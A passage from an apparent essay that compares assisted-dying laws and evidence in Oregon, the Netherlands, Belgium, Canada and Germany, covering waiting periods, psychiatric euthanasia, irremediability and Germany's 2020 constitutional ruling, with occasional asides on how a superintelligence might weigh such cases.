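| 7 days | 49 mm |
| 30 days | 68 mm |

Chochinov and colleagues concluded that the will to live fluctuates substantially, but they based this on the largest changes in patients' ratings, which exaggerate how unsettled people usually were. The average patient stayed for 22 days and could have made more than 40 ratings, so one terrible night or one careless mark was enough to produce a large maximum change. Most patients seem to have been fairly steady most of the time, with occasional sharp swings, though even a single bad night matters a great deal if someone can act on it.

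Oregon's 15-day wait is a reasonable protection against such swings, because a low mood that lasts a few hours is unlikely to explain two requests made two weeks apart. The wait offers no protection once the patient has the medication at home. A superintelligence that wanted to know whether the patient's wish was settled would do better to check on the day the patient plans to take the medication than to lengthen the wait.

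A later analysis of the same patients, described by Psychiatric News, grouped them by how their will to live changed. It stayed high in 58% of them, faded in 18% and grew in 10%. It was low throughout in only five people, or 3%. People who ask for help to die may come disproportionately from that small group, so the study can't be used to estimate how many of Oregon's patients would have changed their minds.

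It does suggest what might change them. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being were the best predictors of the will to live. The patients whose will to live grew had arrived with the worst nausea, which doctors can often treat. *Understanding the Will to Live in Patients Nearing Death* (Chochinov, Hack and colleagues, 2005), a study of 189 people with end-stage cancer, found that hopelessness, feeling like a burden and loss of dignity mattered more than physical symptoms. Feeling like a burden and loss of dignity are also on Oregon's list of concerns. Oregon's doctors must tell patients about hospice care, and 92% of those who died in 2025 were enrolled in it. Hospice staff can treat breathlessness, but convincing someone that she isn't a burden is much harder.

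### Whether these deaths are suicides

Under the Oregon statute published by the Oregon Health Authority, actions that comply with the law do not legally count as suicide, assisted suicide, mercy killing or homicide. This protects doctors from prosecution, and a related clause protects patients' life insurance. Classifying the deaths this way also affects records. In Colorado, for example, the death certificate must give the terminal illness as the cause, according to CDPHE's *Colorado End-of-Life Options Act, 2025 Data Summary* (2026). Legislators can decide how courts and officials treat a death, but not whether it resembles the deaths that suicide prevention workers try to stop.

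In 2017 the American Association of Suicidology (AAS), a suicide prevention organisation, issued a statement that sided with the law. Its lead author was the philosopher Margaret Battin, who has also proposed conditions for rational suicide. In *Development of the AAS Statement on “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”*, Battin (2026) recounts that eight members independently drafted versions and that five more experts, chosen because they might object, then gave their views. None of them rejected the statement altogether.

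The American Association of Suicidology's *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between “Suicide” and “Physician Aid in Dying”* lists fifteen differences. The most important is that suicide cuts short a life that could have gone on indefinitely, while a patient under a law like Oregon's would die soon anyway. It argues that such a patient typically wants to live but can't. She also plans her death with a doctor and usually has her family with her, whereas suicidal people are often isolated and in despair. The statement adds that American laws prevent impulsive decisions with a 15-day wait, though this wait no longer applies to everyone in Oregon. It also accepts that the two categories overlap to an unknown extent.

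Disability activists protested at the association's next annual conference. Their leaflet, Not Dead Yet's *This Is A Call To Conscience!*, accused the AAS of throwing old, ill and disabled people out of the lifeboat. Their main argument is about equal treatment. If a healthy woman of 40 says she wants to die because she has lost her independence, people try to help her live, but if she is sick, a doctor may help her die. The activists conclude that suicide prevention has become a service for healthy people.

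They also feared that others would apply the distinction to people who weren't dying. Not Dead Yet's *Good Old News* reprints a claim by the disability activist Meghan Schrader that a Quebec court did so in 2019, when it cited the AAS statement in the Truchon case. The ruling opened euthanasia to disabled people who were not close to death.

One reply is that Oregon's line depends on prognosis, so a healthy wheelchair user has no more access to the medication than any other healthy person. That is a good answer to the charge that the law singles out disability. And if Schrader is right about the Quebec court, the court applied the statement to people its main argument didn't cover, since they could have lived for decades. But the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about equal treatment. Forty percent of the patients worry about being a burden, and anyone who heard that worry from a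 healthy person would try to do something about it.

The American Association of Suicidology (AAS) withdrew the statement in February 2023. Its *AAS Update on Physician Assisted Death Previous Statement* (2023) does not criticize the statement's content, although Not Dead Yet treated the withdrawal as a retraction. The update refers to a review of all the association's public positions and leaves any new statement to a task force. The association's current page, *Medical Assistance in Dying*, again describes suicide and assisted death as "conceptually, medically, and legally different phenomena", so the association seems to have returned to much the same view.

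Other organisations disagree. The American Medical Association's board rejected the term "medical aid in dying" as misleading in 2025, according to Zero Suicides NH's *AMA Reaffirms Opposition to Physician-Assisted Suicide*. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *IASP Position Statement on Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (2025) defines suicide as intentionally acting to kill oneself and describes a strong potential for overlap with assisted dying, especially when death isn't imminent. The association wants prevention workers to offer everyone who wishes to die the same quality of help, whether or not they qualify for assisted dying, and never to treat some people as "better off dead."

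On that definition, deaths under Oregon's law are suicides, since the patients knowingly end their own lives. The differences the AAS points to concern why people do it and what they lose by it. These differences may be good reasons to treat the deaths differently, but they don't change what the act is. Szabat and Piasecki (2023), in *What is Wrong with the American Association of Suicidology Statement?*, also criticise the distinction for relying on a medical idea of rationality that they find questionable.

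A system instructed to "prevent suicide" would stop Ruth under one definition of suicide and leave her alone under the other, even though her situation would be the same. Its designers would do better to state which deaths it should prevent and why.

### Effects on other suicides

Legal assistance might also change the number of unassisted suicides. The bioethicist David Albert Jones, a critic of such laws, explains in *Suicide Prevention* how the number could rise or fall. Treating some suicides as acceptable might encourage others. But some terminally ill people who would have killed themselves might use the law instead, or feel secure enough to live until their natural death.

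Oregon's own figures can't settle this. If one in twenty of the 400 people who died under the law in 2025 would otherwise have ended their lives without help, the state would have had 20 fewer unassisted suicides that year. In a population of about 4.2 million, the yearly count can easily change that much by chance. To detect an effect this size, researchers would have to compare many places over many years and allow for everything else that affects suicide rates.

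They would also have to count assisted deaths and suicides separately. Adding them together would almost certainly make legalisation appear to raise the total, because some people who use the law would otherwise have died of their illness. If they counted only suicides, the total could fall simply because some deaths had moved into the other category.

### Laws and bills elsewhere

Other American states have followed Oregon. California has had a similar law since 2016, and as in Oregon, terminally ill adults must take the medication themselves, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026). New York lawmakers voted in 2025 to legalise assisted dying, according to *American Medical Association reaffirms opposition to euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a page by Live Action, which campaigns against assisted dying.

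England and Wales came close to legalising assisted dying. The House of Commons backed a bill by 55 votes in 2024 and by 23 in 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026 after peers proposed hundreds of amendments (Fox and James, in *MPs urged to ‘grasp opportunity’ as assisted dying Bill back in Parliament*). The Labour MP Lauren Edwards then introduced a nearly identical bill, which the Commons rejected by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Mondaq, *Assisted Dying Bill Falls At Second Reading*, 2026). Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, expects the debate to continue.

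The defeated bill was stricter than Oregon's law. It had the same six-month limit, but two doctors would have had to assess the patient at least seven days apart, and a panel would then have reviewed the case. The patient would normally have had another 14 days for reflection. The bill also required a "clear, settled and informed wish", so it tested the wish itself as well as the person's circumstances. According to Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* (2026), a new clause meant that people could not qualify because of a condition they had caused by limiting or stopping eating or drinking, so they could not bring themselves within the six-month limit that way.

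### Why a short prognosis matters

All these laws and bills assume that death is near and that nobody can prevent it. If so, a patient wrongly helped to die loses at most a few months, and the AAS cites Dutch studies that put the average loss at about 3.3 weeks. A healthy 30-year-old wrongly helped to die could lose half a century. In Oregon, doctors refer few patients for psychiatric evaluation and have often known the patient for only a month. Such light checks on the wish to die are probably tolerable because the potential loss is small.

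Better forecasts would strengthen this argument, because fewer people with years to live would qualify by mistake. But better treatment would undermine it by making fewer people eligible. If a superintelligence could cure Ruth's cancer, she would no longer qualify, whatever she wanted. If it could cure every fatal disease, nobody would qualify, so in practice Oregon's law would not let anyone choose to die.

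## Suffering without a cure in the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada

The Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, unlike Oregon, sometimes allow people to get help to die when they aren't dying but may suffer for another forty years. Doctors there have to decide whether the condition is irremediable, meaning that there is no reasonable prospect of relieving it or the suffering it causes. They can often establish this for advanced cancer. It is much less clear that anyone can establish it for depression, and all three countries are still debating the question.

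### How the Chabot ruling opened Dutch law to psychiatric patients

Long before parliament passed a law on assisted dying, Dutch judges excused some doctors who had helped patients die. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, they accepted that a doctor's duty to preserve life can conflict with her duty to relieve severe, irremediable suffering. Only clinicians may help, because only they have this conflict of duties. The patient has to want to die, but the doctor is excused because she had no other way to relieve the suffering.

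In 1991 the psychiatrist Boudewijn Chabot helped a 50-year-old woman die. She had lost both her sons, had no physical illness and had turned down treatment for her grief. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that suffering doesn't need a physical cause to justify a doctor's help, and that the patient doesn't have to be close to death. It still convicted Chabot because none of the experts he had consulted had examined her in person, but it didn't punish him. The judges wanted doctors to be exceptionally careful with mental suffering, and held that such suffering isn't hopeless if the patient has freely refused a realistic way of relieving it.

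Eight years later, in the Brongersma case, the same court required a medically classifiable disorder. A Dutch doctor may therefore help some people with severe depression to die, but not someone who is only tired of life.

Parliament wrote most of this into a law that took effect in 2002. Euthanasia is still formally a crime, but according to *Willingness of Dutch general practitioners to grant euthanasia and assisted suicide requests*, a doctor is exempt from prosecution if she meets six "due care" criteria:

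1. The patient's request is voluntary and well considered.
2. The patient's suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.
3. The patient knows the facts about her situation and prognosis.
4. There is no reasonable alternative that would relieve the suffering.
5. The doctor has consulted an independent doctor.
6. The doctor carries out the procedure with due medical care.

The independent doctor must see the patient and give a written opinion, and the treating doctor and the patient must reach the conclusion about alternatives together. Afterwards the treating doctor reports the death to a regional committee, which checks whether she met the criteria. If it decides that she didn't, it passes the case to the public prosecutors and the health inspectorate, who decide whether to take action against her. Because this review happens after the patient has died, it can't correct a mistake.

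### Belgium's extra steps and the latest counts

Belgium also decriminalised euthanasia in 2002. The patient's physical or psychological suffering must be constant, unbearable and caused by a serious and incurable illness or accident. According to *Ghent University Hospital's protocol regarding the procedure concerning euthanasia and psychological suffering*, a patient who is not likely to die soon must wait at least a month between her written request and the euthanasia, and if she is a psychiatric patient, her doctor must consult at least two other doctors, including a psychiatrist.

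A month is long enough to rule out the short crises that survivors of suicide attempts describe, but many depressions last much longer, so doctors have to provide most of the protection. Belgium also limits psychiatric euthanasia to adults and legally emancipated minors, while Dutch law in principle allows requests from the age of 12, as *Exploring the interplay of clinical, ethical and societal dynamics* sets out.

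Psychiatric patients account for a small share of euthanasia deaths in the Netherlands and Belgium. Dutch doctors reported 174 psychiatric cases in 2025, according to Hermans (2026), in *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025*, a letter from the health minister to parliament. That was 1.7% of the 10,341 euthanasia cases recorded by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. In Belgium the figure was 74 out of 4,486, or 1.6%, according to the government site health.belgium.be. Belgian doctors also reported 1,117 cases in which death was not near, up from 932 the year before, but health.belgium.be attributes the increase mainly to patients with several chronic illnesses. At most one in fifteen of those 1,117 cases involved a psychiatric patient.

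A letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025) shows that the number of Dutch euthanasia cases on psychiatric grounds rose from 41 in 2014 to 138 in 2023, then jumped to 219 in 2024. It fell to 174 in 2025. The jump and the fall both look too large to be chance. Nineteen of the patients in 2025 were under 30, compared with 30 the year before, and none were minors.

Critics worry about these young patients in particular. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026), Dutch doctors now interpret "irremediable suffering" more loosely and spend less time on assessments, and a small number of them handle most cases. The last claim doesn't fit the recent figures for patients under 30, since 17 doctors reported the 19 cases in 2025 and 26 doctors reported the 30 cases in 2024. The review committees found no fault in any of these cases, but this is only modest reassurance about the looser interpretation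 because the committees could have loosened their own too.

### What happens to people who ask

Most people who ask for psychiatric euthanasia don't receive it. *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues, 2015) followed 100 people who had asked between 2007 and 2011. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests, and 35 people had died by euthanasia by the end of 2012. Six others had died by suicide. Of the 57 still alive, 48 had put their request on hold because they were managing, with or without therapy, and nine were waiting for a decision.

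Eight of the patients with permission postponed or cancelled because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Some of Oregon's prescriptions may have gone unused for the same reason. The 48% figure is a poor guide to how often other doctors would agree, because the patients had all come to Thienpont, a psychiatrist known to be open to such requests, and she was reporting on her own practice.

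The Dutch studies are larger. Both used the files of Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a centre in The Hague for people whose own doctors won't or can't help them. Its staff first review the patient's medical file, and then a psychiatrist screens the patient in person. Patients who might qualify go on to a full assessment, which can take years. *Patients requesting and receiving euthanasia for psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands* (Kammeraat, van Rooijen and colleagues) covers 1,122 patients of all ages who applied between 2012 and 2018. *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* (Schweren, Rasing and colleagues, 2025) covers 397 applications from 353 people under 24.

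| Outcome | Belgium (Thienpont) | Netherlands, all ages (Kammeraat) | Netherlands, under 24 (Schweren) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died with assistance | 35% | 14% | 3.0% |
| Refused | no separate figure | 58% | 44.8% |
| Withdrawn or on hold | 48% | 22% | 47.3% |
| Died by suicide | 6% | 4% | 4.3% |
| Died in another way | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Still waiting | 9% | left out | left out |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Schweren and colleagues counted every application, and more than half of the withdrawals in their study came before the person had completed the paperwork. Someone who never sent in her medical records may have recovered, or she may have been too ill to deal with the forms.

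Kammeraat and colleagues recorded why people withdrew. Of the 249 who did, 84 said they no longer wanted to die and 82 had decided to continue with therapy. These 166 people slightly outnumber the 154 who died with assistance. Another 21 withdrew because the procedure took too long, and 49 gave no reason. Three people changed their minds just before the appointment at which they were going to die. One of them was worried about the effect on family and friends.

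Many of these people had been ill for over ten years, and a doctor could easily have assumed their wish to die was settled. Kammeraat and colleagues think that the conversations themselves helped, especially for patients with personality disorders, who made up 72% of the withdrawals. Staff take the wish to die seriously while looking for doubts, which often emerge once the family joins in. This is good evidence that a long, open assessment can bring out a change of mind, but it doesn't show how long the change lasted, because nobody followed up with the people who withdrew.

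Schweren and colleagues cite preliminary findings that people often still want to die after the centre has turned them down. They also describe interviews in which patients called their long-term wish to die stable and well considered, but described being suicidal as a loss of control in which they felt trapped. If patients can tell these two states apart, someone with a settled wish to die could also be at risk of attempting suicide during a crisis that has little to do with that wish.

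#### Deaths by suicide during the procedure

In the study of people under 24, 17 applicants died by suicide before the procedure ended, and 12 died with assistance. The suicides happened an average of about two years after the application. Supporters of wider access might say that long waits drive people to suicide, while critics might say that the centre is dealing with acutely suicidal people who need protection.

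The figures fit the critics' description better, though they don't show that anyone handled these cases badly. Schweren and colleagues conclude that young applicants are at extremely high risk and need suicide prevention during the assessment. Since the centre approved only 3% of applications, faster decisions would mostly have meant faster refusals, which might not have saved anyone. But shorter waits could get people into treatment sooner.

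The 12 young people who died with assistance had been ill for most of their lives. Half of those with a recorded age had first seen a mental health professional by age nine. They had tried a median of 11.5 psychiatric medications, 11 had spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and all had received some treatment against their will. Eleven had previously attempted suicide, so the American Association of Suicidology's distinction between suicide and assisted dying wouldn't separate them from people whose suicide doctors would try to prevent.

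### Whether a psychiatrist can know that nothing will help

Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, thinks it is very difficult for assessors to predict whether someone will recover from a mental illness. He told CityNews, in *'A stab in the back'* (2026), that diagnoses can change, and so can the outlook for people doctors had considered treatment-resistant. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides assisted dying and heads the bioethics department at Dalhousie University, replied in the same article that irremediability is hard to define in physical illness too. Doctors sometimes disagree on when a spreading cancer has become incurable, but he thinks the judgment is "doable in both".

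Holland is right that certainty is too high a standard. But the evidence that clinicians can predict outcomes is weaker for depression than for late-stage cancer. Marie Nicolini and colleagues reviewed research on treatment-resistant depression and concluded that clinicians can't accurately predict whether a particular patient will recover in the long run.

The share of "irremediable" verdicts that are wrong also depends on which patients a psychiatrist assesses. Suppose she sees 1,000 people with long, severe depressions, and 300 of them would recover within five years with further treatment. Suppose she can recognise 80% of those who will recover and 80% of those who won't. She would wrongly call 60 of the 300 irremediable, and rightly call 560 of the other 700 irremediable. About one in ten of her 620 "irremediable" verdicts would be wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 were going to recover,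 and she were just as accurate, 20 of her 740 "irremediable" verdicts would be wrong, or fewer than one in 35.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the Dutch centre wants a long history of failed treatment. With each serious treatment, some patients recover, which leaves fewer people who would recover among those still ill. The psychiatrist therefore makes fewer mistakes about the remaining patients, even if she is no better at predicting.

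A mistake can also do much more harm than in Oregon. Eva, another invented patient, is 38 and has had severe depression for 20 years. If she is the one in ten who would recover, a wrong verdict could mean she loses forty good years, which is a strong reason to wait. But if doctors make all ten people wait five years to find the one who recovers, the other nine will together spend 45 years in suffering they call unbearable. Erring on the side of life therefore does real harm here, while delaying a stranger on a bridge for an hour does almost none. A long wait is much easier to justify if good care makes fewer of those years unbearable.

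#### Age and treatments that don't exist yet

The case for waiting is strongest for young people, who have the most to lose and the most time for researchers to find something new. In April 2026, a group of Dutch child psychiatrists proposed a "not now" approach to euthanasia for people under 25. They argued that euthanasia is "usually inappropriate" until at least young adulthood because the brain is still developing, peers and social media easily influence young people, and treatments that fail today may work later (Dutch News, *Child psychiatrists urge pause on some euthanasia for under-25s*, 2026). They did not ask for a fixed age limit. Four of them are also in the working group revising the Dutch psychiatric association's guideline, so the proposal may well affect practice.

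A bereaved father, named in NL Times as Mennen, objected that the proposal considers only the psychiatrists' view. He said a person of 22 may already have suffered severely for ten years. The histories of the 12 young people in Schweren's study suggest that this is realistic for those whom doctors help to die, though it is less realistic for the hundreds who apply. The proposal would affect very few deaths, since only seven people under 25 received euthanasia for psychological suffering in 2025, down from 13 in 2024.

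To call suffering irremediable, Dutch and Belgian doctors have to judge only what medicine can do within a reasonable time. That seems to be the only workable meaning of the term, because nobody could establish that no treatment would ever work for a 22-year-old without forecasting sixty years of medical research.

### Whether the patient must try everything

Eva's doctors have tried several drugs and two kinds of psychotherapy. Her psychiatrist now proposes electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a brief electric current through the brain while the patient is under anaesthetic and often helps people with severe depression. Eva refuses because she is afraid of losing memories of her father.

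In the Netherlands her refusal may end the application, because the Chabot ruling requires that she has not turned down a realistic alternative. Dutch psychiatrists consider a treatment realistic only if it offers a real prospect of improvement within a foreseeable time and its burden is reasonable in relation to the expected benefit. Eva's doctor must take her view into account, but the doctor makes the final decision on whether the risk to her memory is an unreasonable burden.

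Patients often refuse treatment. In 2016, Scott Kim and colleagues reviewed 66 Dutch psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014 that the review committees had published. In 56% of cases, the patient had refused at least one recommended treatment, most commonly for lack of motivation. Consultants had disagreed about 24% of the cases. The committees found only one doctor at fault.

The 56% figure doesn't by itself show that these patients could have recovered, because refusing a twelfth drug after eleven have failed is very different from refusing the first. The reasons for refusing are more worrying. If someone turns down a treatment because depression has convinced her that nothing will work, her refusal is partly a product of the illness. Cholbi would call that distortion. Eva's reason is different because she understands a real risk and cares about what she might lose.

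Kammeraat and colleagues describe how staff at the Dutch centre try to overcome such refusals. The staff tell the patient that she can't lose by trying another treatment, because if it works she may no longer want to die, and if it fails she may get euthanasia. This probably persuades some people to accept treatments that help them. It also gives a patient who is determined to die a reason to accept a treatment without trying to benefit from it, so a failed treatment is weaker evidence that nothing works when euthanasia depends on the failure. Still, in 43% of cases with a main diagnosis of depression, the centre rejected the request because it had found other treatments to try, which suggests that staff usually check a patient's claim that nothing works.

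### Canada's two tracks

The Supreme Court of Canada answered the question about refused treatment differently. In its 2015 Carter ruling, it struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults who clearly consent and have a "grievous and irremediable" medical condition that causes them intolerable suffering. One of its reasons was that the ban led some people to end their lives early, while they could still do so without help. The judges added that a condition can be irremediable even if treatments exist, as long as the patient doesn't find them acceptable. Under that definition, Eva could decide for herself whether the risk to her memories was too great.

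Parliament passed a narrower law in 2016, which covered only people whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". Three years later a Quebec court ruled against that limit in the Truchon case, and in March 2021 parliament created two tracks. On the first, for people whose death is reasonably foreseeable, there is no fixed waiting period. The second track is for everyone else, and it has extra safeguards:

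- The assessment must last at least 90 days, unless the patient is about to lose the capacity to consent.
- If neither assessor has expertise in the condition that causes the suffering, they must consult someone who does.
- The assessors must tell the patient about the other help available, including counselling, disability support and palliative care, and make sure that she has seriously considered it.

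The patient has to consider this help but doesn't have to accept it. Ninety days is much longer than Belgium's month but short compared with the Dutch procedure, in which the 12 young people in Schweren's study waited a median of 41 months.

Canada recorded 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, according to Health Canada figures in *Canadian committee rejects assisted suicide for mental illness*, an article in the conservative American outlet The Lion. About 4% of those people were on the second track. Officials received 22,535 requests that year and found 1,327 applicants ineligible, or about 6%, compared with the 58% whom the Dutch centre refused on psychiatric grounds. Most of this difference presumably arises because nearly all Canadian applicants are already close to death.

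#### The postponed extension to mental illness

The 2021 law excluded people whose only medical condition is a mental illness, but the exclusion was meant to end after two years. Parliament extended it by one year in 2023 and by three more in 2024, according to *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* by Magennis and Carlson (2026), who support access. Unless parliament acts, the exclusion will end on 17 March 2027.

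In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that Canada keep excluding people with mental illness from medical assistance in dying (MAID), the Canadian term for assisted dying, indefinitely (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa should 'indefinitely exclude' people with mental illness from MAID*, 2026). In their *Dissenting Report* (2026), Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells called the committee's process flawed and its evidence poor, and wanted the government to put the question to the Supreme Court.

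The government sided with the committee. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that the lack of medical consensus about the "irremediable nature of certain mental illnesses" concerned him. He also feared that people who couldn't get mental health care might turn to assisted dying instead, according to CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026). At the end of October he introduced Bill C-41, which would make the exclusion permanent. In November the House of Commons voted 225 to 89 to send it to committee, as The Canadian Press reported in *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Both houses still have to pass it before the March deadline.

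The bill would also let people with a disease such as dementia request assisted dying in advance, in provinces that choose to allow it. Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* reports that, according to Fraser, a person who had made such a request but was now content with her life would not be eligible. If so, her present contentment would outweigh even a careful and long-held earlier wish, because the suffering that justified the request isn't there.

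### Whether the exclusion discriminates

Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia, told CityNews that the government's decision felt like "a stab in the back". She has lived with mental illness for more than five decades and seen more than twenty psychiatrists. She believes assisted dying should be an option for people who can't get better however much treatment they endure. Under the exclusion, no assessor will review her history to decide whether she is one of them.

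She objects that the government judges her by the type of illness she has. People with chronic pain or a rare neurological disease can use the second track, even though doctors may struggle to predict how those conditions will develop. If mental illness is excluded because its prognosis is uncertain, some physical illnesses ought to be excluded too. And if a mentally ill person has decision-making capacity, as many do, her diagnosis doesn't make her less able to judge what she can bear.

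Defenders of the exclusion can answer that it reflects what doctors know, not a belief that mentally ill people's choices matter less. A wish to die is often a symptom of depression, unlike most physical illnesses, so the assessor has to separate the illness from the patient's judgment about it, and her tools for doing so are poor. Sockalingam told a parliamentary committee that before Canada went ahead, he would want a well-resourced mental health system and agreed, evidence-based criteria for judging irremediability and for distinguishing a request for assisted dying from suicidal intent.

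This justifies stricter assessment, but a complete and permanent exclusion is harder to defend. It treats Marr like a 19-year-old who has been depressed for a year, although the reasons for caution are much weaker for Marr. Assessors can refuse most applicants and still grant the requests of people with very long histories, as the Dutch centre has done. But nobody knows how many of the 154 people it helped to die would have recovered. Someone who thinks even a few such deaths are too many can still prefer the exclusion, though people like Marr would then go on suffering.

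An Angus Reid poll from May 2026, also reported by The Lion, found that 43% of Canadians supported assisted dying for mental illness alone, 39% opposed it and 19% were unsure.

### Poverty and missing care

Fraser's concern about care raises the possibility that some people ask to die because they are poor or can't get help. In 2022 an Ontario man with chronic back pain, Amir Farsoud, said publicly that he was applying for assisted dying because he was about to lose his home. After strangers donated money, he no longer wanted to go ahead. His condition hadn't changed, so the money seems to have removed his reason for wanting to die. His case shows that this can happen, but not how common it is.

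The statistics on poverty and assisted death are mixed. James Downar and colleagues studied more than 2,000 assisted deaths in Ontario up to 2018 and found that about a quarter of the patients came from the richest fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with about 16% of other people who died. This is good evidence that poverty did not drive most requests in those years, when only people near death could qualify. But it is very little evidence about the second track, which didn't exist yet. In 2024 a committee set up by Ontario's chief coroner found that more than a quarter of people on the second track lived in the most deprived areas, compared with about a fifth of those on the first.

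This difference is not large, and poverty isn't the only possible cause. People with long-term illnesses often can't work, so they would be poorer on average even if nobody asked to die for lack of money. The Dutch data have the same problem. Of the patients whom the centre in The Hague helped to die, 91% were unemployed, and every applicant whose income was on file received social or disability benefits. Decades of severe mental illness would produce such figures whether or not poverty added to the wish to die. To separate the effects of illness and poverty, researchers would have to ask applicants what would change their minds and then, where possible, provide it.

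Lack of treatment is easier to document. Kammeraat and colleagues report that a full assessment took two years on average because of a shortage of psychiatrists. Schweren and colleagues found long treatment histories in the young people who died, but couldn't tell how good the treatments were. They note that some may have been badly delivered or stopped too early. In a medical file, such treatments can look the same as good treatments that didn't work.

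Even when poverty or lack of care drives a request, it isn't obvious that a doctor should refuse it. If she turns Farsoud away, he still loses his home. Some supporters of access argue that denying people the option makes them suffer twice for society's failures. That is a serious argument if the doctor can't do anything about his rent, but it doesn't work for the government, which writes the rules for assisted dying and could also pay for housing. In the Angus Reid poll, 74% of Canadians said the government should first make sure that disabled people have enough housing, income support and services.

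Farsoud's case also shows why a voluntary request is not enough. He understood his situation and nobody was forcing him, so he might well have passed a capacity test. But his suffering was not irremediable in any ordinary sense, because money could relieve much of it.

### When no acceptable remedy exists or is offered

All three countries let doctors help people die who might otherwise live for decades, on the premise that nothing acceptable will relieve their suffering. This can be true because no treatment works, because the patient won't accept one that might, or because nobody provides the help the patient needs. "Irremediable" clearly fits only the first case, but an assessor who meets a patient after years of illness may find it hard to tell which case applies.

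The premise can also become false while the patient's wishes stay the same. A person who qualified last year may no longer qualify once a new drug or a flat with a lift becomes available. If a machine could supply every remedy, the only cases left would be people who refuse one that works. Dutch doctors could not help Eva die if her memories were safe and she still refused treatment for no good reason, but under the Carter definition it would be enough that she found the treatment unacceptable.

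## Germany's right to a self-chosen death

Oregon, the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada all require somebody to decide that a patient's condition is bad enough. The German parliament isn't allowed to impose that requirement. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* that a person may end her life for reasons of her own, and may accept help from anyone willing to give it, as long as she decides freely. Under that rule, it would not have mattered that Edward Brongersma had no serious illness.

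Killing someone at her own request is still a crime in Germany, so she has to perform the final act herself. German sources therefore usually speak of assisted suicide.

### The law the court struck down

Helping with a suicide is not in itself a crime in Germany, but in 2015 parliament made an exception. Under Section 217 of the Criminal Code, anyone who provided or arranged an opportunity for suicide as a "professionalised service" could face up to three years in prison. The law was aimed at people who meant to help repeatedly, whether or not they took payment, so it covered non-profit associations. Doctors who might help more than one patient worried that it covered them too. Parliament feared that such services would make suicide look normal, and that old and ill people would feel pressure to use them.

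Seriously ill people, associations, doctors and lawyers challenged the law, and two complainants died before the judgment. Another told the court that before the ban an association had promised to help him die, and that this promise had helped him accept his illness instead of ending his life straight away. Some of the Belgian patients with permission for euthanasia described the same effect. The psychiatrists and suicide researchers at the hearing agreed that knowing about the option can prevent suicides, at least to a limited extent.

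The judges found it plausible that people would feel pressure, as parliament feared, though no research had proved it. They accepted that the state may act against such pressure, but thought the ban restricted people too much. Once the associations had stopped working, anyone who wanted help had to find a willing doctor, and professional rules in large parts of Germany barred doctors from helping, so the right existed only in theory. Better palliative care could not make up for this, because nobody has to accept it, and the state could not simply refer people to help abroad. The court declared Section 217 void.

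### Why the right doesn't depend on illness

The judges started from two articles of the German constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of one's personality. The court had long derived a "general right of personality" from these articles, which lets people live by their own idea of who they are. The judges reasoned that no decision affects a person's identity as much as whether to go on living, so the right must cover it too.

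The judges held that the right could not be limited to people who are seriously ill, because the state would then have to rate people's motives, which the constitution does not allow. The right applies at every stage of life, and the person does not have to explain the decision to anyone. A law like the Dutch completed-life bill, with its minimum age of 75, would presumably fail in Germany.

The judges also considered an objection close to Kant's, that someone who ends her life destroys the basis of her own dignity. They answered that dignity is the reason people may decide for themselves, so it can't also be the reason to stop them. This is a good answer to a legislator, but it doesn't show that every free suicide is wise or morally right, and a friend may still tell someone that her reasons are terrible. The ruling restricts the state because the state can impose its opinion on people,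 and a superintelligence that could prevent every suicide would be more like the state than the friend.

### Four conditions for a free decision

The right protects only free decisions. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, a decision to die is free if it meets these conditions:

1. The person can form her will and act on it without the influence of an acute mental disorder.
2. She knows everything relevant to the decision, including the alternatives to suicide and what they would lead to.
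3. Nobody is putting undue influence or pressure on her.
4. Her wish is "lasting" to some degree and has "a certain internal stability", a phrase the judges took from a 2019 ruling by Germany's highest criminal court.

The first condition excludes fewer people than it seems to. Experts told the court that about 90% of people who die by suicide have a psychological condition, but that depression limits the capacity to consent in only about 20% to 25%. If they were right, a rule against helping anyone with a diagnosis would exclude nearly everybody, but one that applied only to people whose depression limits their capacity would exclude at most a quarter. The second condition probably excludes many of the others. The experts said people often want to die because of misconceptions or unrealistic fears, and often change their minds when they learn what else they could do.

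To support the fourth condition, the judges state that 80% to 90% of people who survive an unpremeditated attempt later consider it a mistake. That would be much better evidence of retrospective endorsement than the Golden Gate follow-up, which only counted deaths. But the judges name no study, and the figure is so close to the share of survivors who don't go on to die by suicide that someone may have inferred the regret from the survival. The figure also covers only unpremeditated attempts, so it is weak evidence about a person who has spent months corresponding with an association.

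### What the state may do and what nobody has to do

Parliament may still regulate assistance. The judges suggested it could require counselling and waiting periods, license the organisations that offer help, ban particularly risky forms of assistance, and punish anyone who breaks the rules. It may also pay for suicide prevention and palliative care. But it cannot require a terminal or incurable illness, or restrict assistance merely to keep the number of assisted suicides down.

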